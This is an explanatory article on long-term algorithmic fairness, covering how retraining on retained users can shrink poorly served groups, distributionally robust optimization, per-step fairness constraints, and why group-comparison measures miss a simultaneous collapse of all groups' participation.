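# Snapshot and long-run fairness: why disparity measures taken step by step can miss the collapse of a whole population

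## Background: decisions that change who takes part

Algorithmic fairness is the branch of computer science that studies how automated decisions affect different groups of people. Most of its measures compare error rates or approval rates between groups among the people a system serves at a single moment. Research on long-term fairness examines what happens to those measures when the decisions also change the population. For example, people whom a system serves badly can stop using it, and the next measurement then covers only those who stayed.

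Speech recognition is the usual example. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) starts with a recognizer that has millions of users and is accurate overall but makes many errors on minority accents. Users who keep getting errors become discouraged and may quit, and those who quit no longer supply recordings. The developers retrain on the recordings they still receive, so the next version may be worse for the remaining users with those accents.

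Gaps in speech recognition errors between accents have persisted. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 recognizers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets of accented English, measuring word error rate, the number of words wrong, missing or added as a percentage of the words spoken. In every dataset, the error rate was clearly higher for the worst-served accent than for the standard one. The average gap over the period ranged from 9 percentage points (Irish English against standard southern British) to 26 (Vietnamese English against mainstream US). The gap shrank by a statistically significant amount in only two datasets, and in one of those it widened again with the newest releases. Commercial speech-to-speech models have the problem too. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) reports an audit in which two of them answered spoken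 comprehension questions correctly 93.8% and 94.6% of the time for General American voices, but 88.1% and 89.8% for Mandarin-accented ones.

The evidence that users quit is weaker. Metzger and colleagues worked from archived recordings, so they could not tell who gave up on a product, and the review *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) presents the cycle of bad service, low use and scarce data only as something that can happen. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) gives one reason such evidence is hard to find. Once non-native speakers have left, the model receives input only from native speakers, so the operator's data hold little trace of the loss. Retraining on users' data, by contrast, is ordinary practice. Amazon's customer page *Alexa, Echo Devices and Your Privacy* says the company uses requests to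 its voice assistant to train its speech recognition.

### Groups, losses and three criteria

A group is a set of people who share an attribute such as accent, sex, race or age. The operator may not know who belongs to which group, and Hashimoto and colleagues assume that it does not. Group loss, written L, is the average error or burden that a model imposes on a group's members. When each decision is either right or wrong, L is the fraction of decisions about the group that are wrong. For speech recognition, L can be the word error rate. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) reports average word error rates across four commercial recognizers of 20% for African American speakers and 15% for Caucasian American speakers, so L is 0.20 and 0.15 respectively.

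Each standard fairness criterion requires some rate to be equal across groups. Suppose a lender has 500 applicants from group A, of whom 400 would repay, and 100 from group B, of whom 50 would repay. In group A, it approves 320 who would repay and 10 who would default. In group B, it approves 40 who would repay and 15 who would default. D = 1 denotes an approval, and Y = 1 denotes a person who would repay.

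- Demographic parity asks for equal approval rates: Pr(D = 1 | A) = Pr(D = 1 | B). The lender approves 330 of 500 (66%) and 55 of 100 (55%), so it fails.
- Equal opportunity asks for equal approval rates among people who would repay: Pr(D = 1 | Y = 1, A) = Pr(D = 1 | Y = 1, B). Here 320 of 400 and 40 of 50 both come to 80%, so the lender passes.
- Equal loss asks for L(A) = L(B). Counting refused repayers and approved defaulters as errors, the lender makes 90 in 500 (18%) and 25 in 100 (25%), so it fails.

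Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equal opportunity because they thought demographic parity was flawed. Demographic parity lets a lender pick qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. It also rules out a perfect predictor whenever the two groups repay at different rates. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, used the name "equal opportunity" differently, to mean equal false positive rates, where the false positive rate is the fraction of would-be defaulters who get a loan. The lender above fails this version because its rates are 10% for one group and 30% for the other, though Zhang and colleagues note that their analysis is essentially the same under either version.

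All three criteria measure differences between groups, not how well anyone fares. A lender that refuses everyone satisfies the first two, and also satisfies the third if the groups repay at the same rate. *A Sociophonetic Analysis* provides a less artificial example in its figures for individual speech recognizers. IBM's recognizer had a word error rate of 21% for both African American and Caucasian American speakers, so it satisfies equal loss to the nearest percentage point. Amazon's does not, with error rates of 9% for African American speakers and 7% for Caucasian American speakers, but an African American speaker would still do far better with it than with IBM's.

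The criteria also do not depend on the number of people. Hardt and colleagues call theirs "oblivious" because it depends only on the joint distribution of decisions, outcomes and group membership, and a distribution consists of proportions. If every figure in the lending example were divided by five, all three results would stay the same, even though four fifths of the applicants would be gone.

### Headcount, share and participation rate

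Detecting departures therefore requires counting people, and the literature often confuses three ways of doing so. A group's headcount, N, is the number of its members who take part at a given time. Its share, α, is that headcount divided by the headcount of all participants. Its participation rate, ρ, is the headcount divided by the number of people in the group who could take part, including those who never joined and those who left. The table shows three hypothetical futures for group B from the same starting point.

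| | B: potential members | B: headcount N | A: headcount N | B: share α | B: participation rate ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 25% | 50% |
| The service opens in a new region | 40,000 | 12,000 | 24,000 | 33% | 30% |
| Both groups lose users, A faster | 20,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 | 40% | 40% |
| Both groups gain users, A faster | 20,000 | 12,000 | 48,000 | 20% | 60% |

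In the new region, B's headcount and share rise while its participation rate falls. When both groups lose users, B's share rises even though a fifth of its members have left, so anyone who tracks only the share would mistake B's loss for a gain. They would make the opposite mistake when both groups gain users, because B's share falls although more of its members take part.

The choice of quantity matters because different papers use different ones to measure disparity. Hashimoto and colleagues follow shares, and Zhang and colleagues follow the ratio of two shares. *Fair Participation via Sequential Policies* (Raab, Boczar and colleagues, 2024) uses the variance of participation rates across groups. *Asymptotically Fair Participation in Machine Learning Models* (Chen, Li and Zhang, 2023) measures each group's participation rate separately.

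The symbol λ is also easy to misread because the papers define it differently. Hashimoto and colleagues use it for an expected headcount. Chen and colleagues use it for a participation rate, and they use N for the number of potential members, whether or not they take part. So λ = 1 means a single expected user in the first paper and full participation in the second. From here on, N is always a headcount and ρ is always a participation rate, whatever the original notation.

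### How a headcount settles

The basic model of participation has two parts: some of the present users stay, and some new ones arrive. Hashimoto and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues use the same equation for each group:

N(t+1) = N(t) × r + b

Here r is the retention rate, the fraction of current participants who stay for the next step, and b is the number of arrivals. Retention depends on how the system treats the group. Hashimoto and colleagues assume only that r falls smoothly as the group's loss rises. Zhang and colleagues let the cause of departure vary with the application, such as errors in speaker verification or refusals in lending.

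Hold r and b constant for the moment, with r below 1. The headcount stops changing when N(t+1) equals N(t). Call that value N*. Then N* = N* × r + b, so N* × (1 − r) = b, and

N* = b / (1 − r)

With a retention rate r of 0.9 and 1,000 arrivals per step, N* is 1,000 / 0.1, or 10,000 users. At that size, 1,000 people leave at each step and 1,000 replace them. The headcount approaches N* from any starting point because its distance from N* is multiplied by r at every step. A group that begins with 1,000 users has 1,900 after one step, 2,710 after two and about 6,900 after ten. A user stays for 1 / (1 − r) steps on average, here ten, so the settled headcount is arrivals per step multiplied by average stay.

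Small differences in retention make large differences in headcount. With the same 1,000 arrivals, a retention rate of 0.95 gives 20,000 users and a rate of 0.8 gives 5,000. Hashimoto and colleagues often use the simplest retention function, r = 1 − L, under which users leave in proportion to the errors they meet. The fixed point is then b / L. If we use the average word error rates of 20% and 15% as an illustration, two groups with 1,000 arrivals each settle at 5,000 and about 6,700 users, or 43% and 57% of the total.

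As long as b stays fixed in the equation, the headcount can never fall below b, because newcomers still arrive even if every current user quits. Joint collapse, in which participation in every group falls towards zero together, can therefore occur only if arrivals also fall towards zero or the model is different. Raab and colleagues, for example, use a population of fixed size with no separate stream of newcomers, and make each group's participation rate a strictly decreasing function of its current loss.

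### The retraining loop

So far retention has been a constant. In practice it depends on the model, and the model depends on who supplied the data. Models are usually trained by empirical risk minimization (ERM), which picks the parameters with the lowest average loss on the available data. With two groups, and enough data to ignore sampling noise, that average is α(A) × L(A) + α(B) × L(B), so each group counts in proportion to its share. If A has 90% of the participants and B has 10%, a change that lowers A's loss by one point and raises B's by eight still lowers the average by a tenth of a point, so ERM will make it. This can happen without any intent to harm B, and even if the data doesn't record who belongs to which group.

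Retraining by ERM closes a loop of four steps:

1. Decide. The operator deploys a model, and every participant incurs some loss from it.
2. People react. In each group a fraction r stays and b newcomers join, which sets the new headcounts.
3. Data change. The new headcounts give new shares, and with them a new mixture of training data.
4. Retrain. The operator minimizes average loss on that mixture and deploys the result, which starts the next round.

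Suppose groups A and B each start with 10,000 users and gain 1,000 arrivals per round, with retention r = 1 − L and losses of 0.10 for A and 0.12 for B. After one round, A keeps 9,000 users and returns to 10,000 with the new arrivals, while B keeps 8,800 and ends at 9,800. B's share of users falls from 50% to about 49.5%, so errors on B will count slightly less when the next model is trained. This imbalance may disappear over later rounds, or it may grow into disparity amplification, the feedback loop in which a badly served group shrinks, supplies less data and is served even worse.

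Pagan and colleagues call the effect in the second step a sampling feedback loop, because decisions change which people the system evaluates next. They distinguish it from an ML model feedback loop, in which decisions determine which records enter the training data. For instance, a lender learns about repayment only from people it lent to. In their analysis, either kind of loop can perpetuate, reinforce or reduce a bias.

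### Three time horizons

A fairness criterion for such a process has to specify when it applies. A snapshot criterion applies to a single time step, for example by requiring that L(A) and L(B) be equal today. A cumulative criterion applies to a quantity summed over many steps, for example by requiring that two groups receive nearly the same total benefit over ten years. An asymptotic criterion applies to the limit of the process as time goes to infinity. For example, asymptotically fair participation, the criterion of Chen and colleagues, requires every group's participation rate to tend to 1.

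Applying a snapshot criterion at every step does not make it a long-run criterion. In *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020) studied lenders and employers that maximize their immediate gain under a fairness constraint in each round, while applicants respond by becoming more or less qualified. The same constraint could narrow or widen the qualification gap between groups, depending on how people reacted to being accepted or refused.

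Fairness criteria that cover a longer horizon still compare groups. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) surveys cumulative group criteria, most of which sum the familiar rates over time and take the difference between groups. If two groups' benefits start at the same level and shrink at the same pace, that difference is zero at every horizon.

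## One group shrinking: how a model that starts fair becomes unfair

The current idea of disparity amplification comes from two papers. In 2018 Hashimoto and colleagues showed that retraining by ERM can create a disparity between two groups that the model first served equally well, and they proposed a different training method to prevent this. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues showed that common fairness constraints, reapplied at every step, may fail to stop the disparity from growing. Work from 2025 and 2026 confirms the basic mechanism in other models of participation but also describes conditions under which both groups survive.

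### A fair balance that does not hold

Hashimoto and colleagues score a sequence of models by the highest loss that any group suffers in any round. If group A's loss stays at 0.10 while group B's rises from 0.12 to 0.40, the score is 0.40. An operator who wants to keep the score low cannot calculate it without knowing who belongs to which group, and the operator doesn't know this. And if a group's share of the data tends to zero, no training method can control its loss, because the data contain almost nothing about that group.

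The analysis starts from a fair fixed point, a set of group sizes that stays the same from one round to the next while every group has the same loss. A fixed point is stable if small disturbances die away and unstable if they grow. Disturbances are unavoidable because each round's training data are a random sample of users.

The paper's simplest example is a model that outputs a single number, θ. Everyone in group A wants it to be −1, and everyone in group B wants it to be 1. A user's loss, L, is the squared distance between θ and the number they want, and the retention rate is r = exp(−L). ERM sets θ to the average of what the users want, α(B) − α(A), where α is each group's share of the users. When the groups are the same size, θ is 0, everyone has a loss of 1, and each group keeps exp(−1), or about 37%, of its users per round. With 1,000 arrivals per round, each group settles at 1,000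 / (1 − 0.368), or about 1,582 users.

Suppose chance gives A ten extra users and costs B ten, so that they have 1,592 and 1,572. If the model stayed at 0, this imbalance would fade quickly, because only 3.7 of A's ten extra users would remain after one round. But the operator retrains, and θ moves slightly towards A, to −0.006. A's loss falls by a little over 1%, and B's rises by about as much. The better service keeps another 7.4 users in A. A's surplus is therefore about 11 after one round, and it grows by a factor of 3/e, or about 1.10, each round while it is small. It reaches 27 after ten rounds and 72 after twenty.

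The paper notes that the only other fixed points are models that give one group exactly what it wants. In the headcount equation, as θ approaches −1, A's loss approaches zero, hardly anyone in A leaves, and its headcount grows without limit, by nearly 1,000 users per round. B's loss approaches 4, its retention rate falls below 2%, and its headcount drops from 1,582 to about 1,019 users, nearly all of them newcomers. B's share of users tends to zero, though fixed arrivals keep its headcount from doing the same.

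### When disturbances grow

The same reasoning works for more complicated models. For k groups with equal headcounts and equal losses, and a strongly convex loss function (one that curves upwards everywhere, so that it has a single minimum), Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the fixed point is unstable if

M > k(1 − r) / |r′|

Here r′ is the slope of the retention function, which is how much retention changes when loss changes. M measures how strongly the groups' losses respond to a change in the training mixture. Let G be the matrix of slopes of each group's loss with respect to the model's parameters, and let H be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. M is the largest eigenvalue of G H⁻¹ Gᵀ. It is large when lowering different groups' losses requires moving the parameters in opposite directions and the average loss is flat enough to let them move far.

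In the example, the slopes at θ = 0 are 2 for A and −2 for B, and the second derivative of the average loss is 2. With one parameter, M is the sum of the squared slopes divided by the second derivative, so M = (4 + 4) / 2 = 4. The right-hand side is 2(1 − e⁻¹) / e⁻¹ = 2(e − 1), or about 3.44. Since 4 is larger, the fair balance is unstable, which agrees with a growth factor above 1. The paper mistakenly gives the Hessian (the second derivative) as 1/2, which is its inverse. A Hessian of 1/2 would make M equal to 16, but the paper's result of 4 and its conclusion are correct.

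If users leave in proportion to the errors they meet, a more accurate system is easier to unbalance for a given M. In this case r = 1 − L, so the right-hand side of the condition is k × L. For two groups, it is 0.6 when both have a loss of 0.3, and 0.2 when both have a loss of 0.1. Users of a more accurate system stay longer, which gives an accidental surplus in one group more time to influence the next models.

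Median estimation is even less stable. If loss is the distance from θ rather than its square, ERM returns the median of what users want. With equal groups, every value between −1 and 1 gives the same average loss. One extra user in A moves the model to −1, and no retention function can make the fair solution stable.

### Training against the worst case

Hashimoto and colleagues propose distributionally robust optimization (DRO) as a remedy. DRO considers every distribution within a certain distance of the observed data and minimizes the loss on the one where the model does worst, whereas ERM uses only the observed data. If the set of distributions is wide enough to include each group on its own, the worst-case loss is at least as high as any group's loss. Lowering it therefore limits every group's loss, without requiring the operator to know who belongs to which group.

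To measure distance, they use the chi-square divergence. Let w be the number of times more often an example appears in the alternative distribution than in the observed data. The divergence is the average of (w − 1)² over the observed data. A group with share α can become at most 1/α times as common as it is now, which happens when all the data come from it. Hence the radius they choose:

radius = (1/α − 1)²

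The radius is 16 for a group with 20% of users and 81 for one with 10%. To set the radius, the operator needs only a lower bound on the smallest group's share. The radius is larger than it needs to be, because a group with 20% of users whose data don't overlap with anyone else's lies at a divergence of only 4. A ball of radius 16 therefore also contains many distributions that match no real group, and DRO protects against those too.

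In practice, DRO training ignores every example whose loss is below a cutoff and penalizes the others by the square of the excess. An operator can tune the cutoff like any other training setting and use ordinary gradient descent. In the median problem with a 90% majority at −1 and a 10% minority at 1, ERM returns about −1, while DRO returns a value close to 0, the midpoint between the groups. With three groups at the corners of a triangle, the only stable outcomes under ERM are the corners, where one group dominates, while the only stable outcome under DRO is equal proportions.

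The paper's Proposition 4 extends this protection beyond one round by showing that a group whose loss is low enough will keep its share above a chosen floor in the next round. Suppose the floor is 20%, the group supplies 25% of arrivals, and no group ever keeps more than 90% of its users. The group must then keep at least 1 − 0.1 × 0.25 / 0.20, or 87.5%, of its own users. If r = 1 − L, its loss must not exceed 12.5%. If DRO can hold the worst-case loss below that level in every round, the group's share never falls below the floor. Hashimoto and colleagues concede that this condition is hard to verify in practice.

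The guarantee concerns shares, and it says little about headcounts. Take the same group and the same floor, but suppose that the service is so poor that no group keeps more than 20% of its users. The required retention rate is now 1 − 0.8 × 0.25 / 0.20 = 0, so the guarantee holds however high the losses are. A system that drives away four fifths of its users every round passes, provided that it drives them away from every group. (DRO itself would try to reduce those losses. The point is only that a floor under shares cannot detect them.)

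DRO also lowers average accuracy. Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe (2022), in *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, proved that repeated retraining with DRO settles on a stable model if the population reacts mildly enough to each new one. They then compared it with repeated ERM on synthetic data, with 80% of people in group A and 20% in group B. People in their simulation adjust their features to get a better decision, rather than leaving. With the smallest reaction they tested, the accuracies after 30 rounds were:

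| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 89.3% | 54.0% | 83.4% |
| DRO | 68.7% | 67.0% | 68.4% |

DRO nearly closes the gap by raising B's accuracy by 13 percentage points and lowering A's by about 21. If people could leave, and did so in proportion to errors, then with 800 arrivals per round in A and 200 in B, headcounts would settle at about 7,480 in A and 430 in B at the ERM accuracies, and at about 2,560 and 610 at the DRO accuracies. Switching from ERM to DRO would therefore add about 170 users to B but shrink the service as a whole by 60%.

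The choice of target is also open to objections. Hashimoto and colleagues take it from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a just arrangement makes the worst-off group as well off as possible, and they accept that criticisms of Rawls, such as extreme aversion to risk, apply to it too. In practice, DRO also cannot distinguish a badly served minority from corrupted records, since both have high loss. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) repeats this objection and adds that better worst-case performance doesn't guarantee better scores on the usual group fairness measures, although some studies have found that it helps. Hashimoto and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice and admissions, because the "minority" it protects may not be the group that has suffered discrimination.

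### One simulation and one survey

In the first of two tests of DRO, Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups of points drawn from two Gaussian distributions. A horizontal boundary classifies both groups well, but the best linear classifier for either group alone gets only 50% of the other group right. In the simulation, 1,000 users joined each group every round, and users left in proportion to errors. With ERM, both groups started with high accuracy, but on most of the ten runs the minority's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. With DRO, the minority's accuracy stayed at 80%. Even when the minority made up 1% of the data, DRO classified 75% of its members correctly.

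The paper reports that by round 500 almost none of the samples come from the losing group, but this is again a proportion. At 50% accuracy, a group with 1,000 arrivals per round still settles at 2,000 users. Those users become a tiny share of the total because the other group, with few errors and few departures, has been accumulating users for hundreds of rounds.

In the second test, Hashimoto and colleagues built ten autocomplete systems from a corpus of 366,361 tweets. Five used ERM and five used DRO, and the proportion of tweets in African American English ranged from 10% to 90%. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, each used one system to retype ten tweets, either all in African American English or all in Standard American English. They then rated how happy they were with the task from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the suggestions for their own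 writing. The study collected 1,000 responses, 50 for each combination of system and dialect.

With DRO, retention for African American English rose from 70% to 85%, and the median satisfaction score rose from 3.7 to 4.0. Both figures fell slightly for Standard American English. With constant arrivals, the gain in retention doubles the long-run headcount of the African American English group, because a group that keeps 70% of its users settles at 3.3 times its arrivals, and one that keeps 85% settles at 6.7 times.

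However, the study measured "retention" as the fraction of workers who said they would use the system, and did not observe anyone staying or leaving. The researchers fitted curves to those answers and used them in the headcount equation, since running a live service over many rounds would have cost too much. The study also assigned workers a dialect to type, which they did not necessarily speak. The result is good evidence that DRO made a better autocomplete system for African American English, but weaker evidence about how real users would behave over time. Under DRO, workers were happier with the system when typing the minority dialect than the majority one, apparently because they valued help with slang more than help with common words. The loss that the models minimized was therefore an imperfect guide to what would make a user stay.

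### Fairness constraints that feed the loop

DRO works without group labels, but many operators have them. Their natural response to a drift between groups would be to impose a standard fairness criterion in every round. Zhang and colleagues examined the effects of doing this.

In their main model, an operator gives each person a score and accepts everyone above a threshold, which may differ between groups. In each round, the operator picks the two thresholds that minimize average loss, weighting each group by its share, subject to a fairness constraint. They compare four constraints: the same threshold for both groups, equal acceptance rates (demographic parity), equal false positive rates (their version of equal opportunity) and equal loss.

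Their central assumption, a monotonicity condition, is that whenever a group's share rises, the operator's next decision raises that group's retention rate and lowers the other group's. Theorem 1 applies this condition to the case where the headcounts start in the same ratio as arrivals and both are growing, as they will be in a new service. If A's retention rate is lower than B's in the first round, A's share falls in every later round, and the gap between the two retention rates widens each time. If the two rates start equal, they stay equal and the shares don't change.

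Theorem 2 shows that this condition holds whenever people leave because of the same loss that the operator is minimizing, as long as a change in the groups' shares changes each group's loss. An operator who gives more weight to A will accept a higher loss for B in exchange for a lower one for A, which makes people in B more likely to leave and people in A more likely to stay.

Theorem 1 gives the direction of the drift but not its size. For that, Zhang and colleagues derive the limit of the headcount ratio, assuming that the distribution of scores in each group is fixed:

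N(A) / N(B) → (b(A) / b(B)) × (1 − r(B)) / (1 − r(A))

The formula is the ratio of the two groups' settled headcounts. Each headcount is b / (1 − r), where b is the group's constant number of arrivals per step and r is its retention rate in the final state. If arrivals are equal and the final rates are 0.9 for A and 0.7 for B, A ends up with three times as many users as B. The ratio is finite unless one group's retention reaches 100%, so the paper's phrase "diminishing entirely" describes an extreme case. Even then, only the other group's share of users falls to zero, not its headcount, because arrivals are constant.

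A group can shrink under this equation, although a footnote in the paper's appendix makes the stronger claim that both groups always grow. The mean-estimation example satisfies the conditions of both theorems if A has slightly more arrivals than B. In that case, B grows from 1,000 users to nearly 1,600 while the imbalance is still small, then shrinks to about 1,020.

Equal opportunity and demographic parity don't prevent this because they tie the groups' thresholds together. With no constraint, the operator would give each group the threshold that suits that group best, regardless of the groups' shares. Each group's retention rate would stay constant, and there would be no feedback loop. The first three constraints create the loop because when one threshold goes up, the other must go up too to keep the rates equal. If A would be best served by a higher threshold and B by a lower one, the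 operator has to compromise, and it settles closer to the optimum of the group with the larger share. That group then has fewer errors, keeps more users and gets still more weight in the next round. Approval rates or false positive rates remain exactly equal throughout.

The lender in the background section satisfied equal opportunity as Hardt and colleagues define it, but its error rates were 18% for group A and 25% for group B. If each group gained 1,000 people per round and lost a share equal to its error rate, A would settle at about 5,560 people and B at 4,000, even before any retraining.

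Equal loss, by contrast, keeps representation where it was if departures depend only on loss. Groups with equal losses then have equal retention rates, and the formula above reduces to the ratio of arrivals. But equalizing losses can require making the model worse for one group. Suppose the best thresholds would give losses of 10% for A and 20% for B. B's loss cannot go below 20%, so the operator can equalize losses only by deliberately choosing a worse threshold for A. If A's loss rises to 20%, then with 1,000 arrivals per group and r = 1 − L, A's headcount drops from 10,000 to 5,000 while B's stays at 5,000, so the groups are equally represented but nobody in B is better off.

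Equal loss also preserves representation only if people leave because of loss. Loan applicants may instead leave because they were refused, whether or not the refusal was a mistake, and in that case equal approval rates preserve representation. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a criterion has to equalize whatever drives departures. When they modeled people as responding only to the kind of error that affects them, such as wrongful refusal for those who would have repaid, none of the four criteria preserved representation.

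Zhang and colleagues therefore propose to work backwards. Given a model of how people arrive and leave, the operator looks for pairs of thresholds that bring the ratio of the groups' settled headcounts as close as possible to the ratio of their arrivals, and uses those pairs as its fairness constraint. This requires knowing how people behave, which they admit operators rarely do. The method also gives no protection before the headcounts settle, because it selects thresholds only by their final state. In their simulation, the selected thresholds always violated the fairness target at the beginning.

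*Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* reached a similar conclusion seven years later about platforms that match users with each other. It says that relying only on fairness makes improvements in retention "a matter of luck".

*Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026) argues that equal treatment keeps users only when the exposure it requires happens to match what both popular and less popular users need to stay.

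### Synthetic groups and census records

Zhang and colleagues first simulated two groups with bell-shaped score distributions and varied the number of arrivals in each. Under the equal-loss constraint, the final shares matched the shares of arrivals. Under the other three constraints, the system ended up mostly with group B, even in cases where A had more arrivals. B's qualified and unqualified members were easier to tell apart, so the operator could reduce average loss by favouring B. A group can therefore shrink even if it starts as the majority. In some cases, a small change in arrivals led to very different final shares.

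Two variations of the model made the unfairness worse. In the first, decisions gradually change people's scores, for example because people the system treats badly try harder. If this happens slowly enough, the groups drift apart faster. In the second, poor accuracy also deters newcomers, so headcounts can fall below arrivals, and the operator has to learn its thresholds from the users who remain. The shrinking group then has less weight in the average and too few records for the operator to learn from.

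They also trained classifiers on Adult, a dataset of US census records, to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They split the people by sex, race or nationality and used the results to illustrate the steady drift that the theorems predict. Census records don't show anyone leaving a service, so the researchers simulated the departures, using the same equation and equal arrivals. The experiment shows that classifiers trained on real data make errors that could start the loop, but not that people would respond to those errors by leaving.

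### Later confirmations and corrections

The most direct recent test of the theory is a theoretical paper, *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (Saig and Rosenfeld, 2025), which treats groups of users like competing species. A group's share grows if predictions are more accurate for it than for other groups, and shrinks if they are less accurate. There is no constant inflow of new users to keep a shrinking group from disappearing.

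They prove that if the operator always deploys the most accurate classifier for the current population, every stable outcome contains just one group. Balanced outcomes may exist, but they are unstable, as in the mean-estimation example. The proof uses the fact that, for any fixed classifier, overall accuracy is a straight-line function of the groups' shares. The best achievable accuracy is the upper edge of these lines, which is a convex curve. Such a curve is highest at one of its ends, where a single group makes up the whole population. Retraining moves the population up this curve, so overall accuracy improves as a group disappears, and an operator who watches only that figure will think the system is getting better.

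Saig and Rosenfeld also show that a group can disappear without retraining. If the operator trains the model once and never updates it, the group with the highest initial accuracy still eventually takes over. Retraining changes which group takes over, and it makes balanced outcomes possible in principle.

Saig and Rosenfeld correct the earlier picture by accounting for imperfect learning. Real systems minimize a smoother substitute for the error rate, using limited data, and often memorize some of that data. Saig and Rosenfeld construct cases in which these imperfections make coexistence stable. In one, training on either group alone would bias the classifier against that group's rarer class, but the two biases cancel when both groups are present. A group that grows at the other's expense then loses more from the other's decline than it gains from its own growth.

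They looked for both patterns in image recognition, with simulated population changes. In the first experiment, one group was ordinary photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset and the other was their mirror images. Coexistence was better for everyone, with 93.5% accuracy compared with 92.6% when only one group was present, but it was unstable. In the second, a network learned handwritten digits from partly mislabelled data, and one group had mostly even digits while the other had mostly odd ones. Here coexistence was the only equilibrium, and it was stable. So ERM doesn't always widen the gap between groups, and whether it does can depend on details of the training method that have nothing to do with fairness.

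An operator can also stabilize a balance between groups deliberately. Saig and Rosenfeld propose that if the target is 50% each and one group has fallen to 40%, the operator should weight the training data as if that group made up 60%. In their simulation of the photograph experiment, this made the unstable balance stable. Like DRO, the method gives more weight to people who have little influence on the average, but it needs group labels and a target.

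The review *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes feedback at a different point in the loop, where the makeup of the current population influences who joins. The platform has a fixed size, and everyone who leaves is replaced immediately. A population that starts balanced comes to over-represent the group with more interest in the platform's content. Total headcount never changes, so tracking it would not reveal this shift.

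When services compete, a user who leaves one may join another. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022) extended the single-service models to several services that retrain on their own users. In *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*, Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026) study a market in which a user sometimes goes to a habitual favourite and otherwise to whichever service has the lowest loss for them. They prove that when habit decides at least half the time, in some markets a service ends up with a model that fits its loyal users perfectly but is arbitrarily bad for the population as a whole, even though a model that works well for everyone exists. The service cannot find that model because it gets no data from the users it would need to learn from.

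The proposed fix is for a service to query its competitors' models and train partly on their answers. This works if those models are good enough, for instance if one belongs to a market leader that serves most people well. In semi-synthetic experiments on film ratings, census records and product reviews, it closed the accuracy gap left by ordinary training. A group that one service has lost may therefore be well served by another, but an operator cannot tell from its own records whether the group has switched to a competitor or given up on the technology altogether.

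## Every group shrinking: why comparing groups does not reveal it

In disparity amplification, one group loses ground to another, so a comparison between groups will eventually show it. If every group shrinks at once, the comparison may show nothing. To justify their criterion of asymptotically fair participation, Chen and colleagues imagine the participation rates of all groups decaying to zero together. They write that this would be undesirable, but it would satisfy the condition in Hashimoto and colleagues' earlier work on disparity amplification. It would fail Chen and colleagues' criterion, which requires every rate to tend to 1.

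The argument has five steps:

1. Participation in every group falls towards zero.
2. No group falls faster than any other.
3. A measure that compares groups at each step therefore never finds a growing disparity.
4. The outcome is bad all the same.
5. So a process can pass such a test at every step and still end badly.

Chen and colleagues don't state step 2, but some versions of the argument need it. Suppose groups A and B each have 10,000 potential members. A starts with 6,000 users and B with 4,000. Both lose 20% of their users at each time step and gain none.

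| Step | A: headcount | B: headcount | B: share | B's participation rate as a fraction of A's | Gap in participation rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 | 4,000 | 40% | 0.67 | 0.200 |
| 5 | 1,966 | 1,311 | 40% | 0.67 | 0.066 |
| 10 | 644 | 429 | 40% | 0.67 | 0.021 |
| 20 | 69 | 46 | 40% | 0.67 | 0.002 |

After 20 steps, almost 99% of the users have left. The shares and the ratio have not changed, and the gap has shrunk by 99%, so an operator who tracks the gap would report steady progress. The variance of participation rates, which Raab and colleagues use, falls even faster, from 0.01 to about 0.000001.

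The gap shrinks whenever both groups collapse, even if step 2 is false. The difference between two participation rates can't be larger than the higher rate, so when both tend to zero, the gap does too. If B lost 25% of its users per step instead of 20%, it would have 13 left after 20 steps. Its share of users would have dropped from 40% to 16%, and its participation rate from 67% of A's to 18% of A's, so both measures would show that B was doing worse. The gap would still have fallen from 0.2 to less than 0.006.

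### Two properties from the measurement of inequality

Economists who measure income inequality want to compare Luxembourg with India, and this year with fifty years ago, so they usually require an index to have two properties. Scale invariance means that multiplying everyone's income by the same number leaves the index unchanged. Replication invariance, also called population invariance, means that merging a population with an exact copy of itself does too. Both properties are sensible for measuring how unequally people share a total, but they also prevent the index from showing how large the total is or how many people share it.

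Research on algorithmic fairness has borrowed these indices. *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (Speicher, Heidari and colleagues, 2018) assigns each person a benefit from a decision and measures how unequal the benefits are. It lists population invariance among the properties that make such indices attractive for measuring unfairness. In the paper's main version, a person gets a benefit of 1 for a correct decision, 0 for an undeserved refusal and 2 for an undeserved approval. One version of the index is half the variance of the benefits divided by the square of their mean.

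Their example has ten people. One classifier decides six cases correctly, wrongly refuses two people and wrongly approves two. The mean benefit is 1 and the variance is 0.4, so the index is 0.2. A second classifier makes six errors, three of each kind, and scores 0.3, so it is more unfair by this measure. If the first classifier served 10,000 people with the same proportions of errors, and all but ten of them left with those proportions unchanged, the index would be 0.2 both before and after.

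Which property keeps a disparity measure constant during a joint collapse depends on what is being measured. The collapse multiplies every group's participation rate by the same number, so any scale-invariant measure of those rates stays constant. It also removes people without changing the distribution of treatment among current participants, so any replication-invariant measure of that treatment stays constant. The error rates and approval rates in the background section fall into this second case.

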